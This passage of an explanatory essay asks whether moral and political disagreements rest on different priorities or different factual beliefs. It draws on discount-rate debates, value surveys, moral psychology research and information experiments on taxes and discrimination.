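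So the three-quarters figure measures how much of the gap comes from the two value terms, not how much Stern and Nordhaus differ in what they care about. Much of their dispute is about whether to determine a society's priorities by observing what people do with their money or by ethical argument. *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, attributes Stern and Nordhaus's different views on the urgency of climate action largely to this question. More data on interest rates would not settle that question, because Stern could accept every figure and still deny that it shows what we owe future generations.

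Both men's positions later changed. Drupp and colleagues give Nordhaus's long-run rate as 4.5% in his 2008 book, one percentage point below the rate in the table. A growth forecast of 1.5% would produce that rate with his value terms unchanged. In his 2018 calculations, he kept time preference at 1.5% but lowered aversion to inequality to 1.45. Stern later put more emphasis on the size of the damage, arguing in 2013 that economic models grossly underestimated the risks of climate change. Their disagreement about the damage is factual, and the discount rate does not capture it.

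### What discounting experts agree on

Others in the field might not divide along the same lines as Stern and Nordhaus. In 2001 Weitzman published a survey of more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred rates ranged from −3% to 27%, but he did not ask for their reasons. In 2014 Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals and asked them to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect future generations. The experts gave a recommended discount rate, their own figure for each term of the Ramsey rule, a forecast of the interest rate on safe investments, and the lowest and highest discount rates they would be comfortable recommending. Of the 197 who took part, 185 gave numbers.

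| Question | Median | Range of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0 to 8% | 1.47 |
| Aversion to inequality | 1 | 0 to 5 | 0.85 |
| Growth of consumption | 1.6% | −2 to 5% | 0.91 |
| Safe interest rate | 2% | 0 to 6% | 1.32 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 0 to 10% | 1.62 |

The experts disagreed about every term. The most common answer for time preference was zero, and 38% of experts chose 0.1% or less, but half chose 0.5% or more. With the average answers in the formula, changing time preference by one standard deviation moves the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for aversion to inequality and 1.2 for growth. If the three answers were unrelated, the two value terms, time preference and aversion to inequality, would account for roughly three quarters of the variation, much as they do in the disagreement between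 Stern and Nordhaus.

Yet the experts agreed much more about which discount rates were acceptable. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, and 92% accepted at least one rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%. When they had to name a single figure, 30% recommended Stern's rate or lower, 9% recommended Nordhaus's or higher, and the other 61% recommended something in between.

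The experts do agree, but only loosely. The median lower limit was 1% and the median upper limit 3.5%. An expert with those limits would accept valuing the $1,000 of damage at anywhere from $30 to $368. Experts may have accepted 2% partly because they were unsure of their own figures or thought it a sensible compromise, without agreeing that it was right.

The survey also suggests that the formula may leave out some sources of disagreement. Drupp and colleagues calculated the rate implied by each expert's own three terms, and it matched the rate the expert recommended in only 36 cases. On average the implied rate was 3.5%, over a point higher than the recommended one. A common extension of the formula lowers the rate to account for uncertain growth. But for the 97 experts who recommended less than the formula implied, this would explain the difference only if growth were typically about three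 times as variable as economists usually assume.

Experts' comments suggest other reasons for their different rates. Those who mentioned that natural goods will become scarcer, and so more valuable, recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the rest. Those who mentioned uncertainty, or said that rates should decline over time, recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower. Others argued for higher rates because governments could earn more by investing elsewhere. Many of these reasons are beliefs about how the world will develop that don't fit under any of the three terms.

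Drupp and colleagues also asked how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations and how much to expected returns on financial assets. Eighty per cent of experts thought both were relevant, and the average weight on justice was 62%. These weights were closely related to the rates experts recommended. An expert who put all the weight on returns would be expected to recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who put it all on justice. This supports the view that experts in general, like Stern and Nordhaus, are divided over whether to observe the rate or choose it, though most do not take either side completely.

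### The same policy for different reasons

Economists may have no special authority on what we owe future generations, so Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. They found 46 who had written on discounting, and 29 replied in 2016 and 2017. The philosophers' average recommended rate was 2.27%, the same as the economists'. All but one of those who gave a range were comfortable with 2%.

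Their reasons differed. According to the earlier working paper, 64% of the philosophers who answered gave a time preference of zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The philosophers also gave more weight to justice, 79% on average, and none wanted to rely on market returns alone. In their comments, economists mostly suggested technical improvements to the formula, such as allowing for uncertainty. Philosophers more often questioned whether adding up discounted wellbeing was the right method, and appealed to the rights of future people or to duties not to harm them. One thought it acceptable to care more about those who are "nearer and dearer" to us. Another refused to say how much weight justice should have compared with the facts, arguing that we cannot know what justice requires until we know the facts.

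Nesje and colleagues then put each group's median answers into an updated version of Nordhaus's own model of the economy and the climate. The philosophers' medians were a time preference of 0.075% and an aversion to inequality of 1.25, against 0.5% and 1 for the economists. In the model, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 did $219 of harm with the philosophers' answers and $227 with the economists'. With either group's answers, the best policy kept warming to about 1.4°C at the end of the century.

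The philosophers showed more concern for equality in both terms, but the effects on the discount rate cancel out. Their lower time preference raises the value of preventing future damage, and their higher aversion to inequality lowers it because future people will probably be richer. With growth of 1.7%, the economists' average forecast, the Ramsey rule gives 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7 = 2.2% for the philosophers and 0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2% for the economists.

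This agreement rests on few answers, since only 15 of the philosophers answered any of the numerical questions and only ten gave both terms the model needs. Those who thought the whole approach mistaken were probably among the least likely to give a number, so the survey may overstate how far philosophers agree with economists. Also, no philosopher gave the combination of median answers. When the researchers ran the model separately for each person and took the median result, the harm per ton fell to $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists. The two groups' results were still close, but they were about half the earlier figure.

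A later study, *Meta-emulation* (2025), compares both groups of experts with the published research on the cost of carbon and finds that this research assumes more impatience than either group recommends. Replacing its time preferences with the economists' would raise the median estimate by $21 per ton of carbon (about $6 per ton of carbon dioxide), and using those from Nesje and colleagues' survey would raise it by $56 (about $15). On aversion to inequality, the two groups largely agree with each other and with the published research. The study also finds that the research underestimates the damage from climate change, a factual error that makes its cost estimates too low.

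The agreement between philosophers and economists also depends on a shared forecast. If consumption stopped growing, the median philosopher's rate would fall to 0.075% and the median economist's to 0.5%, and they would value the $1,000 of damage at about $928 and $607. With growth of 3%, the philosopher would give the lower value, $22 compared with the economist's $30. One philosopher in the survey thought that climate change might push growth anywhere between −2% and 2%. If both groups accepted a forecast near the bottom of that range, they would still agree about the facts, but their different priorities would begin to affect their recommendations.

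## Surveys and interviews on moral and political disagreement

There is no formula like the Ramsey rule for abortion, immigration or the treatment of animals, so psychologists have asked large numbers of people how important various values are to them, and have interviewed people about their moral judgements and the beliefs behind them.

### How similar people's priorities are

Different priorities can explain disagreements only if people's priorities differ. Schwartz and Bardi found surprisingly little difference between nations' average priorities. Between 1988 and 1998, researchers gave the same questionnaire to about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, about 19,000 students in 54, and representative or nearly representative samples of adults in 13. Respondents rated more than fifty values as guides in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).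 Schwartz and Bardi combined 45 of these values into ten types and averaged the ratings.

Adults in the 13 nations rated benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) highest. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) tied for second. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed, and power came last. Teachers and students gave nearly the same order. When Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ten averages with those of all the other nations, the median correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

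The main exceptions were the black African samples and the students in Fiji and the Philippines, who rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Among Ugandan students the correlation was only 0.57. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that cooperation in large, crowded households, which averaged more than ten people, depends on obeying shared rules. If they are right, people with much the same needs can rank values differently because they live in different conditions. Some of the gap may be measurement error, since respondents in six samples, most of them African, did not clearly distinguish several value types.

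Groups whose value ratings are highly correlated can still have serious conflicts. American students' ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, yet the Americans ranked universalism seventh, while students worldwide ranked it third. The correlations are also high partly because people everywhere rate power low. Political arguments are more often about freedom, equality and safety, which belong to the value types self-direction, universalism and security, respectively. The 13-nation averages for these three types were 4.42, 4.42 and 4.38, too close for Schwartz and Bardi to separate statistically. So people around the world agree that helping friends matters more than dominating others, but the averages show no common view on whether freedom, equality or safety should give way when they conflict.

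Averages also hide disagreement within a country. If half the population put security far above freedom and the other half did the reverse, the averages would match those of a country where everyone rated the two equally.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared the whole spread of answers instead. Using World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries, they calculated how much different groups' answers overlapped on 22 subjects, including Schwartz's ten value types, trust and moral attitudes. If two groups' answers form bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by 80% when their averages are half a standard deviation apart, which psychologists call a medium difference.

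| People grouped by | Average overlap | Subject on which two groups overlapped least | Overlap on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 84% | Sexual and personal morality | 6% |
| Religion | 91% | Domestic violence | 66% |
| Income | 96% | Left or right in politics | 79% |
| Education | 96% | Sexual and personal morality | 74% |
| Age | 96% | Importance of excitement | 65% |
| Gender | 97% | Importance of excitement | 90% |

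These figures show that a person's gender, age or income is a poor guide to their priorities, but not that people share priorities. If half of all men and half of all women opposed abortion, the two groups would overlap completely even though half the population disagreed with the other half. Small differences between groups can also decide votes. If two groups overlap by 80% and people vote yes whenever their score is above the midpoint between the two averages, about 60% of one group will vote yes and about 60% of the other will vote no.

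Overlap was lowest on specific moral questions, such as whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified. On a scale from 1 for never to 10 for always, the average answer was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands. People in the two countries may hold different beliefs about these practices or weigh the values involved differently, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

People tend to overestimate the differences between groups. When Hanel and colleagues showed participants ordinary bar charts of two groups that overlapped by 80%, the participants judged them only 65% similar.

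### Whether liberals and conservatives care about different things

Psychologists disagree sharply about how left and right compare, a question Hanel and colleagues did not examine. In "Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations" (2009), Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek argued that people judge right and wrong by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked volunteers how relevant each concern was to their moral judgements, whether they agreed with moral statements, and how much money they would want for breaking various taboos. They also compared the language of sermons in liberal and conservative churches. Liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all five concerns more equally.

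Moral foundations theory comes close to the view that politics is a dispute about priorities. *Spanning our differences*, a paper on moral disagreement among doctors, summarises Haidt as holding that opponents often weight the foundations differently.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in newer data, but most people exaggerate it. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* asked participants to answer as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. The participants were right that liberals care more about harm and fairness and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity, but they overestimated the differences.

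The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues reject the idea that the two sides have different moral foundations. They think everyone condemns an act to the extent that they see someone harming a vulnerable victim, and that people disagree about who is vulnerable. Gray sets out this view in his book *Outraged* (2025). According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Polarization Teaches us About Harm and Human Understanding*, he thinks everyone agrees that it is wrong to kick a cat or abuse a child, but people disagree about who else is vulnerable.

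Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, criticise the evidence for separate moral foundations. In the original data, people's loyalty and authority scores correlated at 0.88, so it is hard to see them as independent concerns. They also argue that the loyalty, authority and purity questions favour conservatives by asking about patriotism, church leaders and sexual purity. Other researchers found that liberals cared more than conservatives about obeying authorities whom liberals respect, such as environmentalists.

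The high correlation is evidence against separate mental mechanisms, but the claim about priorities doesn't need them. Someone can give loyalty more weight than a neighbour does, whether or not the brain handles loyalty separately from authority. The objection about biased questions matters more because, if it is right, the survey measures which groups people like. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* tested this by changing the group that the questions mentioned, and found some support for both explanations. Conservatives still gave loyalty, authority and purity more importance than liberals did when the questions were about a politically moderate group. But when the questions were about conservatives, conservative participants showed more concern about harm than liberals did, reversing the usual pattern. Siding with one's own group in this way is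 a conflict of interest as much as a difference in priorities.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Womick and colleagues asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how far people and things were "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. In a pilot study, an orphan girl averaged 4.1 and the chief executive of a large company averaged 1.9.

They then gave 400 people short descriptions of six controversial acts. Three were acts that liberals tend to condemn, such as detaining illegal immigrants for long periods, and three were acts that conservatives tend to condemn, such as burning the American flag. As expected, conservatives judged the first set less immoral than liberals did and the second set more immoral. Among people who rated the targets equally vulnerable, the link between politics and moral judgement was about 38% weaker for the acts that liberals condemn and a third weaker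 for those that conservatives condemn. So beliefs about vulnerability may explain a little over a third of the left–right gap on these issues.

Another study of 932 people grouped the targets into four themes, and a study of 1,832 religious Americans repeated the ratings. In the table, a minus sign means that more conservative people gave lower vulnerability ratings. For the study of 932 people, the last column gives the share of the variation in moral judgements that these ratings explained beyond politics and moral foundations.

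| Theme | Examples | Correlation with conservatism (932 people) | Correlation with conservatism (1,832 religious people) | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Rainforests, coral reefs | −0.36 | −0.25 | 10% |
| "The othered" | Undocumented immigrants, transgender people | −0.47 | −0.41 | 5% |
| The powerful | State troopers, corporate leaders | 0.29 | 0.15 | 2% |
| The divine | God, the Bible | 0.26 | 0.08 | 4% |

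The extra shares are small, meaning that politics and moral foundations already predicted most of what the vulnerability ratings could. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, the published version with twelve studies, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) conclude that vulnerability usually explains the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the foundations do. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that 484 people in one of these studies answered questions about eight issues, and that vulnerability ratings were the much better predictor on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups.

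The two sides agree about more than the correlations suggest. Dolan reports that people on the far left and the far right both rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, but liberals saw a very large gap and conservatives a much smaller one. Liberals and conservatives can therefore rank potential victims in the same order and still make opposite decisions about them, just as two councillors can both rank journey time above woodland and vote differently on the bypass.

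### Whether beliefs about vulnerability are factual

Womick and colleagues class beliefs about vulnerability as factual rather than moral. If they are right, much of the argument between left and right is about how the world is, and evidence about who suffers could narrow it. The University at Buffalo's account of the research likewise suggests that the shared concern for the vulnerable gives people somewhere to begin when they debate divisive issues. <br>

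Some evidence suggests that the ratings also contain moral judgements. "Mistreatment" and "victimisation" are moral words, since to mistreat someone is to wrong them. A person who thinks the police deserve more respect may call them vulnerable to mistreatment for that reason, while accepting the same injury statistics as everyone else.

The Bible and the flag are a good test, because nobody can injure them in the ordinary sense. In a study of 396 people, Womick and colleagues found that conservatives were more likely than liberals to rate these objects as vulnerable and as somewhat alive. The researchers take this as a sign that the ratings are sincere. But on the five-point scales, participants gave the objects an average of 2.4 for vulnerability and only 1.4 for being alive, hardly more than the 1.1 they gave a frying pan and a block of concrete. The belief that the objects were alive accounted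 for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable. Much of the rest may be a value judgement that people ought to treat them with respect.

Beliefs about vulnerability can change moral judgements, at least in one experiment Dolan describes. In it, 506 people read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less wrong, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more wrong. The writing task probably gave nobody new information about executives or homelessness, and it may have worked by directing sympathy. If so, the experiment shows more about how attention affects priorities than about how facts do.

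Defenders of moral foundations can also point to acts that people condemn although nobody seems to suffer. Haidt's best-known example is a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. He argued that people immediately feel this is wrong and look for reasons afterwards. Gray's side replies that people do see some harm in such stories, even if the stories were meant to be harmless. Both sides can therefore explain why people who call an act wrong also call it harmful. On Gray's account, people condemn the act because they see harm in it, while Haidt can say that they report harm because they already condemn the act.

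Disagreement about apparently harmless acts may also depend on how people think. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, gave American adults three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who did better were less likely to see a moral wrong in victimless acts, such as wearing pyjamas to work or a consensual relationship between adult siblings. Political orientation did not fully account for this difference.

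Even people who share a concern about harm may weigh it differently. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, three studies in the United States and Britain found that liberals' judgements depended more on an act's consequences than conservatives' did, though the two groups were equally sensitive to moral rules. Neither Haidt's five foundations nor Gray's account of victims would predict this kind of difference in priorities.

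### Interviews that changed the facts

Surveys can show that beliefs and moral judgements are correlated, but not that changing one would change the other. Interviewers can ask people whether it would. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel had a particular reason to ask, because he thought that people share a basic morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he found that most children by the age of four say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. If everyone learns early that unprovoked harm is wrong, it is puzzling that adults disagree so much about abortion.

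In *Judging Social Issues* (1991), Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb interviewed students about killing, rape and theft, and about abortion, homosexuality, pornography and incest. Royzman and colleagues report that virtually all the students thought killing, rape and theft would be wrong whatever the law or custom. Their views on the other issues were much less consistent. For example, they judged incest between consenting adults more seriously wrong than the other disputed acts, yet 53% thought it should be legal in the United States and 68% in another country.

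Turiel and his colleagues traced opposing judgements about abortion, homosexuality and pornography largely to different factual beliefs, which they called informational assumptions. Students who condemned abortion and those who accepted it tended to disagree about when life begins. *Dimensions of Political Reasoning* (Oosterhoff, 2015) gives the example of homosexuality, which people judged according to whether they thought it was biological or a choice.

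In another 1991 study, Wainryb went further by asking people to judge an act again while supposing that the opposite of their assumption was true. For example, someone who approved of a father spanking his son because it would teach the boy to behave would have to suppose that spanking teaches children nothing. People's judgements generally changed with the assumption. The assumption was a crux for them, in the sense used for the bypass, and their conclusion could reverse while their priorities stayed the same.

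This is some of the most direct evidence that factual beliefs lie behind moral disagreement, but it relies on people's ability to predict their own reactions. People can easily say they would oppose spanking if it did not work when nobody is asking them to give up the belief that it does. A parent who accepted evidence against spanking might find another reason to approve of it. If Haidt is right that people often judge first and look for reasons later, this would be common.

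People may also choose their assumptions to suit their values. Oosterhoff surveyed 340 American high-school students and found that those who blamed crime on the individuals who commit it were more supportive of several kinds of law. But these students also tended to hold more authoritarian values. A survey taken at one time can't show whether their beliefs about crime shaped their values or their values made those beliefs attractive.

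### Whether "when life begins" is a factual question

The evidence from abortion depends on treating the beginning of life as a factual question. It is one in the sense that an embryologist can say when fertilisation produces a new organism with its own genes, when the heart starts to beat and when a foetus could survive outside the womb. But both sides in the abortion debate can accept all of these answers and still disagree about whether a new organism already has a right to life or acquires one only when it can feel, or survive on its own, and more embryology would not settle that disagreement.

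The question of when life begins resembles the councillors' disagreement about whether newly planted trees replace an ancient wood. Someone who says that life begins at conception often means that an embryo is a being it is wrong to kill, which is closer to a moral conclusion than to a fact that would support one. Wainryb's method would then tell us little about abortion, because a person who supposes that the foetus is not yet a life in this sense has already supposed most of the answer.

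For some religious people the belief is factual in a different way. If they think God gives the embryo a soul at conception, they are making a claim about what exists, and rejecting it might well change their minds about abortion. But no experiment or observation could check that claim. The vulnerability studies have the same difficulty. In one, conservatives gave four-week-old foetuses higher ratings for vulnerability than liberals did, but the two sides disagree about whether a foetus can be a victim in the first place.

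Other assumptions in these interviews concern ordinary facts that researchers can study, such as whether spanking improves children's behaviour, whether pornography leads people to commit violence, and how far homosexuality has biological causes. But an answer matters only to someone whose principles make it relevant. A person who thinks it unfair to blame people for what they did not choose may change their mind on learning that homosexuality is not a choice, while a person who objects to the acts themselves may not.

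Agreement about the status of the foetus would not end the abortion debate either. In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a foetus is a person from conception. She argued that abortion is often permissible anyway, because a right to life does not automatically include a right to use someone else's body. People who agree that the foetus is a person can still disagree about priorities, in this case how to weigh a woman's control of her body against the life of the foetus.

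### Looking for disagreement that survives shared facts

A few philosophers have looked for a moral disagreement that remains when both sides accept the same facts. Richard Brandt lived near the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, to study their morality. He reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi children caught small birds and kept them on strings as toys, often breaking their legs or wings, so that the birds soon died. Hopi adults did not seem to think this was seriously wrong, whereas most white Americans of the time would have called it cruel.

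Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as a Hopi belief that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found no sign of either. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans probably disagreed about the importance of animal suffering itself. If so, they agreed on the relevant facts but gave one value different weights.

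The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this case in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008) to argue against the view, common among philosophers who believe in moral truths, that people would come to agree about morality if they knew all the facts and reasoned well. One secure counterexample would refute the claim that everyone would agree, but it would not show that such cases are common. Brandt found few cases he considered convincing, partly because anthropologists had seldom recorded what people believed about the practices they approved or condemned.

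The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts even the Hopi case. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that an observer cannot establish that two groups share all the relevant beliefs. The people interviewed may not speak for the rest of their community, and they may leave out assumptions so familiar that they don't think to mention them. The same act may also mean something different to the people who take part in it than to the observer. An outsider who sees children tormenting a bird may not know what the Hopi understand the children to be doing.

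This objection is hard to answer completely, because nobody can list every belief that might be relevant. But by the same standard, nobody could show that two neighbours in one American town agree on the facts about abortion, or that their disagreement would disappear if they did. Moody-Adams's argument is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims on both sides, and it gives no special support to the view that moral disagreements are really factual.

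An observer can rule out particular explanations of a disagreement, and Brandt ruled out two of the most obvious. But the Hopi and white Americans, who both thought that a bird feels pain, might still have differed over how much it suffers. Two people who give suffering exactly the same weight could judge the children differently if one believes that the bird's pain is slight and the other believes that it is intense. Brandt could ask the Hopi whether birds feel pain, but neither he nor they could measure how much.

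## Experiments that give both sides the same information

Brandt asked the Hopi what they believed about birds, and Wainryb asked her students to imagine that the facts were different. Experimenters can instead change people's beliefs by giving them evidence, then see whether their opinions change too. In an information experiment, researchers tell a randomly chosen group of participants something true about an issue and compare their answers with those of participants who weren't told. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the information.

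If a disagreement is mainly factual, giving both sides the same information should bring their beliefs together, and then their conclusions. If it is mainly about priorities, their beliefs should come together while their conclusions stay apart. An experiment can test this only if it changes beliefs, so researchers have to measure beliefs as well as conclusions. Opinions can also change without the disagreement narrowing. If both sides start out equally mistaken in the same direction, correcting the mistake will change both sides' opinions but leave them as far apart as before.

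### Inequality and the estate tax

Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, ran experiments of this kind with about 10,000 Americans, most of whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 4,000 took part in the main experiment, in 2011 and 2012. Roughly half of them used an interactive page that showed where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if incomes at every level had grown equally since 1980. They also learned that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and that the estate tax, a US federal tax on property people leave when they die, affected only the largest 0.1% of estates.

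The last column of the table compares each change with the gap between self-described liberals and conservatives who had not seen the information.

| Question | Without the information | Change | Change as a share of the liberal–conservative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points | 36% |
| Inequality has increased | 74% | +12 points | 54% |
| Raise taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points | 11% |
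| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points | 10% |
| Ideal average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points | 9% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points | 204% |

Beliefs about inequality moved much more than opinions on most policies did, as the priorities explanation predicts. Support for food stamps, which help poor families buy food, did not change reliably. The shares in the last column only give a sense of scale, because liberals and conservatives may have moved by the same amount.

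The estate tax comes closer to the pattern that Friedman expected, in which people disagree with a policy because they are wrong about its effects. In a follow-up experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues tested two versions of the estate-tax page on its own. One showed a mansion and mentioned levelling the playing field, and the other gave the facts in four plain sentences. Only 12% of the people who saw no information knew what share of people who die leave an estate that pays the tax. The plain version raised that share by 38 percentage points and support for a higher tax by 11 points. The mansion version raised knowledge by 32 points and support by 29. So the fact alone changed some minds, and the picture and the appeal to fairness probably changed more.

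When Kuziemko and colleagues questioned 145 people again a month later, those who had seen the information were still 20 percentage points more likely to favour a higher estate tax, down from 34 points at first. However, only 14% of the people the researchers tried to reach answered. In the main experiment, 20% of the people who saw the information dropped out, compared with 9% of the others. The main results kept the same direction whether the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out held the average liberal view or the average conservative view.

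### Discrimination in hiring

A stricter test needs a fact that people misjudge in opposite directions, so that learning the truth brings their beliefs closer together. Haaland and Roth (2021) used such a fact in *Beliefs About Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*. They told 1,382 Americans about an experiment in which researchers sent employers identical CVs under typically white or typically black names. CVs with white-sounding names had to be sent out ten times on average to get one callback. Participants guessed the number for black-sounding names, with a $2 bonus for the right answer, which was 15.

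About 35% guessed too low and 55% too high. On average, Democrats guessed about seven CVs more than Republicans. Haaland and Roth then told half of the participants the answer. To check whether people had absorbed the answer rather than just repeated it, they asked everyone about a similar experiment on Airbnb, where hosts had turned down 51% of requests from guests with white-sounding names. Among participants told the CV answer, those who had guessed too low raised their estimate of the rejection rate for black-sounding names by 4.2 points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by 5.8 points.

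Their opinions did not converge in the same way. The information had almost no effect on support for giving qualified black candidates preference over equally qualified white ones, helping them find jobs, or hiding applicants' names from employers. This was true both for people who had guessed too low and for those who had guessed too high. But when participants could either keep a few dollars of real money or give $5 to a civil rights organisation, those who had guessed too low gave somewhat more after learning the truth, by 0.16 of a standard deviation.

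Just after reading about discrimination, people may hide opinions that seem unacceptable, so in a second experiment Haaland and Roth waited about a week and then asked 1,720 people for their views in what looked like an unrelated survey. The participants still remembered much of what they had learned. Their estimates had moved about 60% of the way from their first guesses to the true number of CVs. Their support for the policies again did not converge. Together with a third experiment, the results cover 5,220 people, enough to rule out all but small average effects on these opinions.

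The experiment suggests that changing people's beliefs about how bad discrimination is does little to change their support for preference in hiring or help with finding jobs. Among people who did not get the information, those who thought discrimination was worse were more likely to support these policies, so a survey alone would have suggested that the belief mattered more. Most of that link probably has another source, such as political outlook.

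In an earlier study of immigration, though, Haaland and Roth gave people research evidence about its effect on the labour market, and both beliefs and attitudes to immigration converged. For many people, views on immigration seem to have depended on its effect on jobs, while views on hiring preferences did not depend on the number of extra CVs.

### What explains the partisan gap on taxes

An experiment on a single fact can't show which of many considerations divides two sides. For *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva surveyed 2,784 Americans about income tax and 2,360 about the estate tax in 2019. She asked what they thought the taxes did to the economy, who gained and lost, what was fair, and how much they trusted the government. She then calculated how much each consideration contributed to the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' support for higher and more progressive taxes.

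For each view, the method multiplies two numbers. The first is how much more common the view is among Republicans than among otherwise similar Democrats. The second is how strongly the view predicts opposition to the tax among people who gave the same answers on everything else. The results are the same whatever order the views are taken in, unlike the results of replacing Stern's numbers with Nordhaus's one at a time.

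| Consideration | Income tax | Estate tax | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners are entitled to their income, or parents to pass on their wealth | 21% | 41% | Mainly value |
| Inequality is not a serious problem | 21% | 12% | Mixed |
| Less trust in government | 23% | About 20% | Mixed |
| Taxes hurt the economy, or lower taxes on the rich benefit everyone | 15% | 4% | Mainly factual |
| Unexplained | 18% | 19% | |

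Stantcheva concludes that the partisan gap comes from different ideas of fairness and views of government, and much less from different beliefs about economic costs. The shares support this, but they don't show that the gap is mostly about priorities, because the classification in the last column is debatable. Her measure of whether inequality is a serious problem combines estimates of how unequal the country is with judgements about whether that is bad. Trust in government is partly a prediction about whether officials will waste the money. Values explain 65% of the gap on income tax and 73% on the estate tax if we count both measures as values, but only 21% and 41% if we count them as factual.

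Even the view that high earners are entitled to their income may depend on a factual belief. In Stantcheva's income tax survey, 78% of Democrats but 41% of Republicans thought people are rich because they had more advantages than others, rather than because they worked harder. Two people who both want to reward effort could disagree about taxing the rich only because they disagree about how people become rich.

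Stantcheva also tested some of these considerations in an experiment, using short videos like lessons in an introductory economics course. One explained how taxes redistribute income and argued that a dollar is usually worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Another explained how taxes can discourage work and encourage evasion. A third covered both and ended with a scale weighing benefits against costs.

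The video about economic costs changed beliefs but not opinions. People who saw the income tax version became more likely to think that taxing high earners hurts the economy, but no less likely to support taxing them. The video about redistribution raised support for progressive income taxes by 23% of the partisan gap, and the combined video, which also explained the costs, raised it by 18%. Each of these two videos raised support for the estate tax by roughly 30% of the gap.

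This is good evidence that many people's views on taxes don't depend much on economic costs. But on the whole the videos moved both parties in the same direction, and the gap between them remained. Stantcheva found only one significant difference in how Democrats and Republicans changed their policy views, and it was in response to the video on the costs and benefits of the estate tax.

### Why a belief can change without changing an opinion

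A null result like Haaland and Roth's fits the claim that people have different priorities, but it may also mean that people did not fully believe the information. In a separate experiment, Haaland and Roth told 1,060 people the result of the CV study and asked them to explain it. Among Republicans, 38% said it was not generally true that employers favour white applicants, compared with 13% of Democrats. Republicans did change their estimates on average when they learned the result, but someone may accept one study's result and still doubt that it describes the country.

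Researchers may also have corrected the wrong belief. Opposition to preference in hiring may depend on whether people think such programmes help those they are meant for, and learning the number of extra CVs doesn't settle that. In Haaland and Roth's second experiment, the small group of Republicans who had underestimated discrimination became more likely to think that affirmative action had hurt black Americans. Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2024), in *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, found that Americans disagree about the size of racial gaps in income, but disagree most about what causes them. Correcting every mistaken figure about the gaps could leave the disagreement about causes in place.

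One piece of information can also change two beliefs in ways that have opposite effects on support for a policy. Kuziemko and colleagues' page on inequality made people more worried about inequality but lowered the share who trusted the government from 16% to 13%. Suppose someone's support for a welfare programme equals their concern about poverty multiplied by the share of the money they expect to reach the poor. If their concern rises from 10 to 12 while the expected share falls from 0.5 to 0.42, their support rises only from 5.0 to 5.04.

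Kuziemko and colleagues tested the role of trust separately by asking some people questions about lobbyists and the government's rescue of Wall Street banks. These questions lowered trust in government but did not change how serious people thought poverty was. Support fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which employers pay. So some people who seemed not to care enough about inequality to act on it may have cared but doubted that the government would help.

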